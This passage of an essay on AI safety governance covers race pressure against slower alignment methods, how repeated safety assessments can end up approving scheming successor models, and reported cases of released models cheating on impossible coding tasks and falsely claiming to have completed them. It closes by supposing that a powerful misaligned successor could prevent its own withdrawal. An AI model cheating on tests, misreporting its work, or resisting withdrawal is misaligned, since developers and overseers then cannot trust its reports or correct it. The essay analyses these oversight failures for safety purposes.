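Irving told 80,000 Hours that an alignment method that works might be two to ten times slower than one that doesn't, and that a company in an all-out race would find it hard to choose the slower one. He thinks even a little government pressure to coordinate could change that. He also says that agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI companies and some national leaders, could be enough to slow development down. Greenblatt would ideally like developers to advance only after something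 like a safety case shows that it is safe, but he thinks this is unlikely.

Pressure can lead developers to accept wrong assessments even when nobody falsifies a result. Suppose an assessment team wrongly approves 20 percent of scheming successors. If a developer commissions three independent assessments and deploys the successor when any one of them is favourable, it will approve about 49 percent of schemers. If it required all three to be favourable, it would approve under 1 percent. Developers might end up following the first rule without intending to, by commissioning another assessment after each unfavourable one and stopping when they get a favourable one.

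In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 even though it cheated on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though it falsely claimed to have completed such tasks. Poor results on a measure of honest behaviour evidently don't always prevent a release. But the companies had measured and published these faults, and may have reasonably judged them tolerable in models of this ability. These cases are not false acceptances, and they don't show that commercial pressure changed anyone's judgement.

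The withdrawal of Claude Fable is even harder to interpret. According to Gradient Institute, five days after the model's release, a US government directive required Anthropic to withdraw it for anyone who wasn't a US national, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users. Because the order came from outside, the case doesn't show whether a developer would stop a profitable release because of its own safety assessment. Nor does it show that Anthropic's assessment was wrong. It does show that a company can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. A misaligned successor with enough power might prevent that, and if the successor's safety assessment had been convincing, nobody would be trying to withdraw it.
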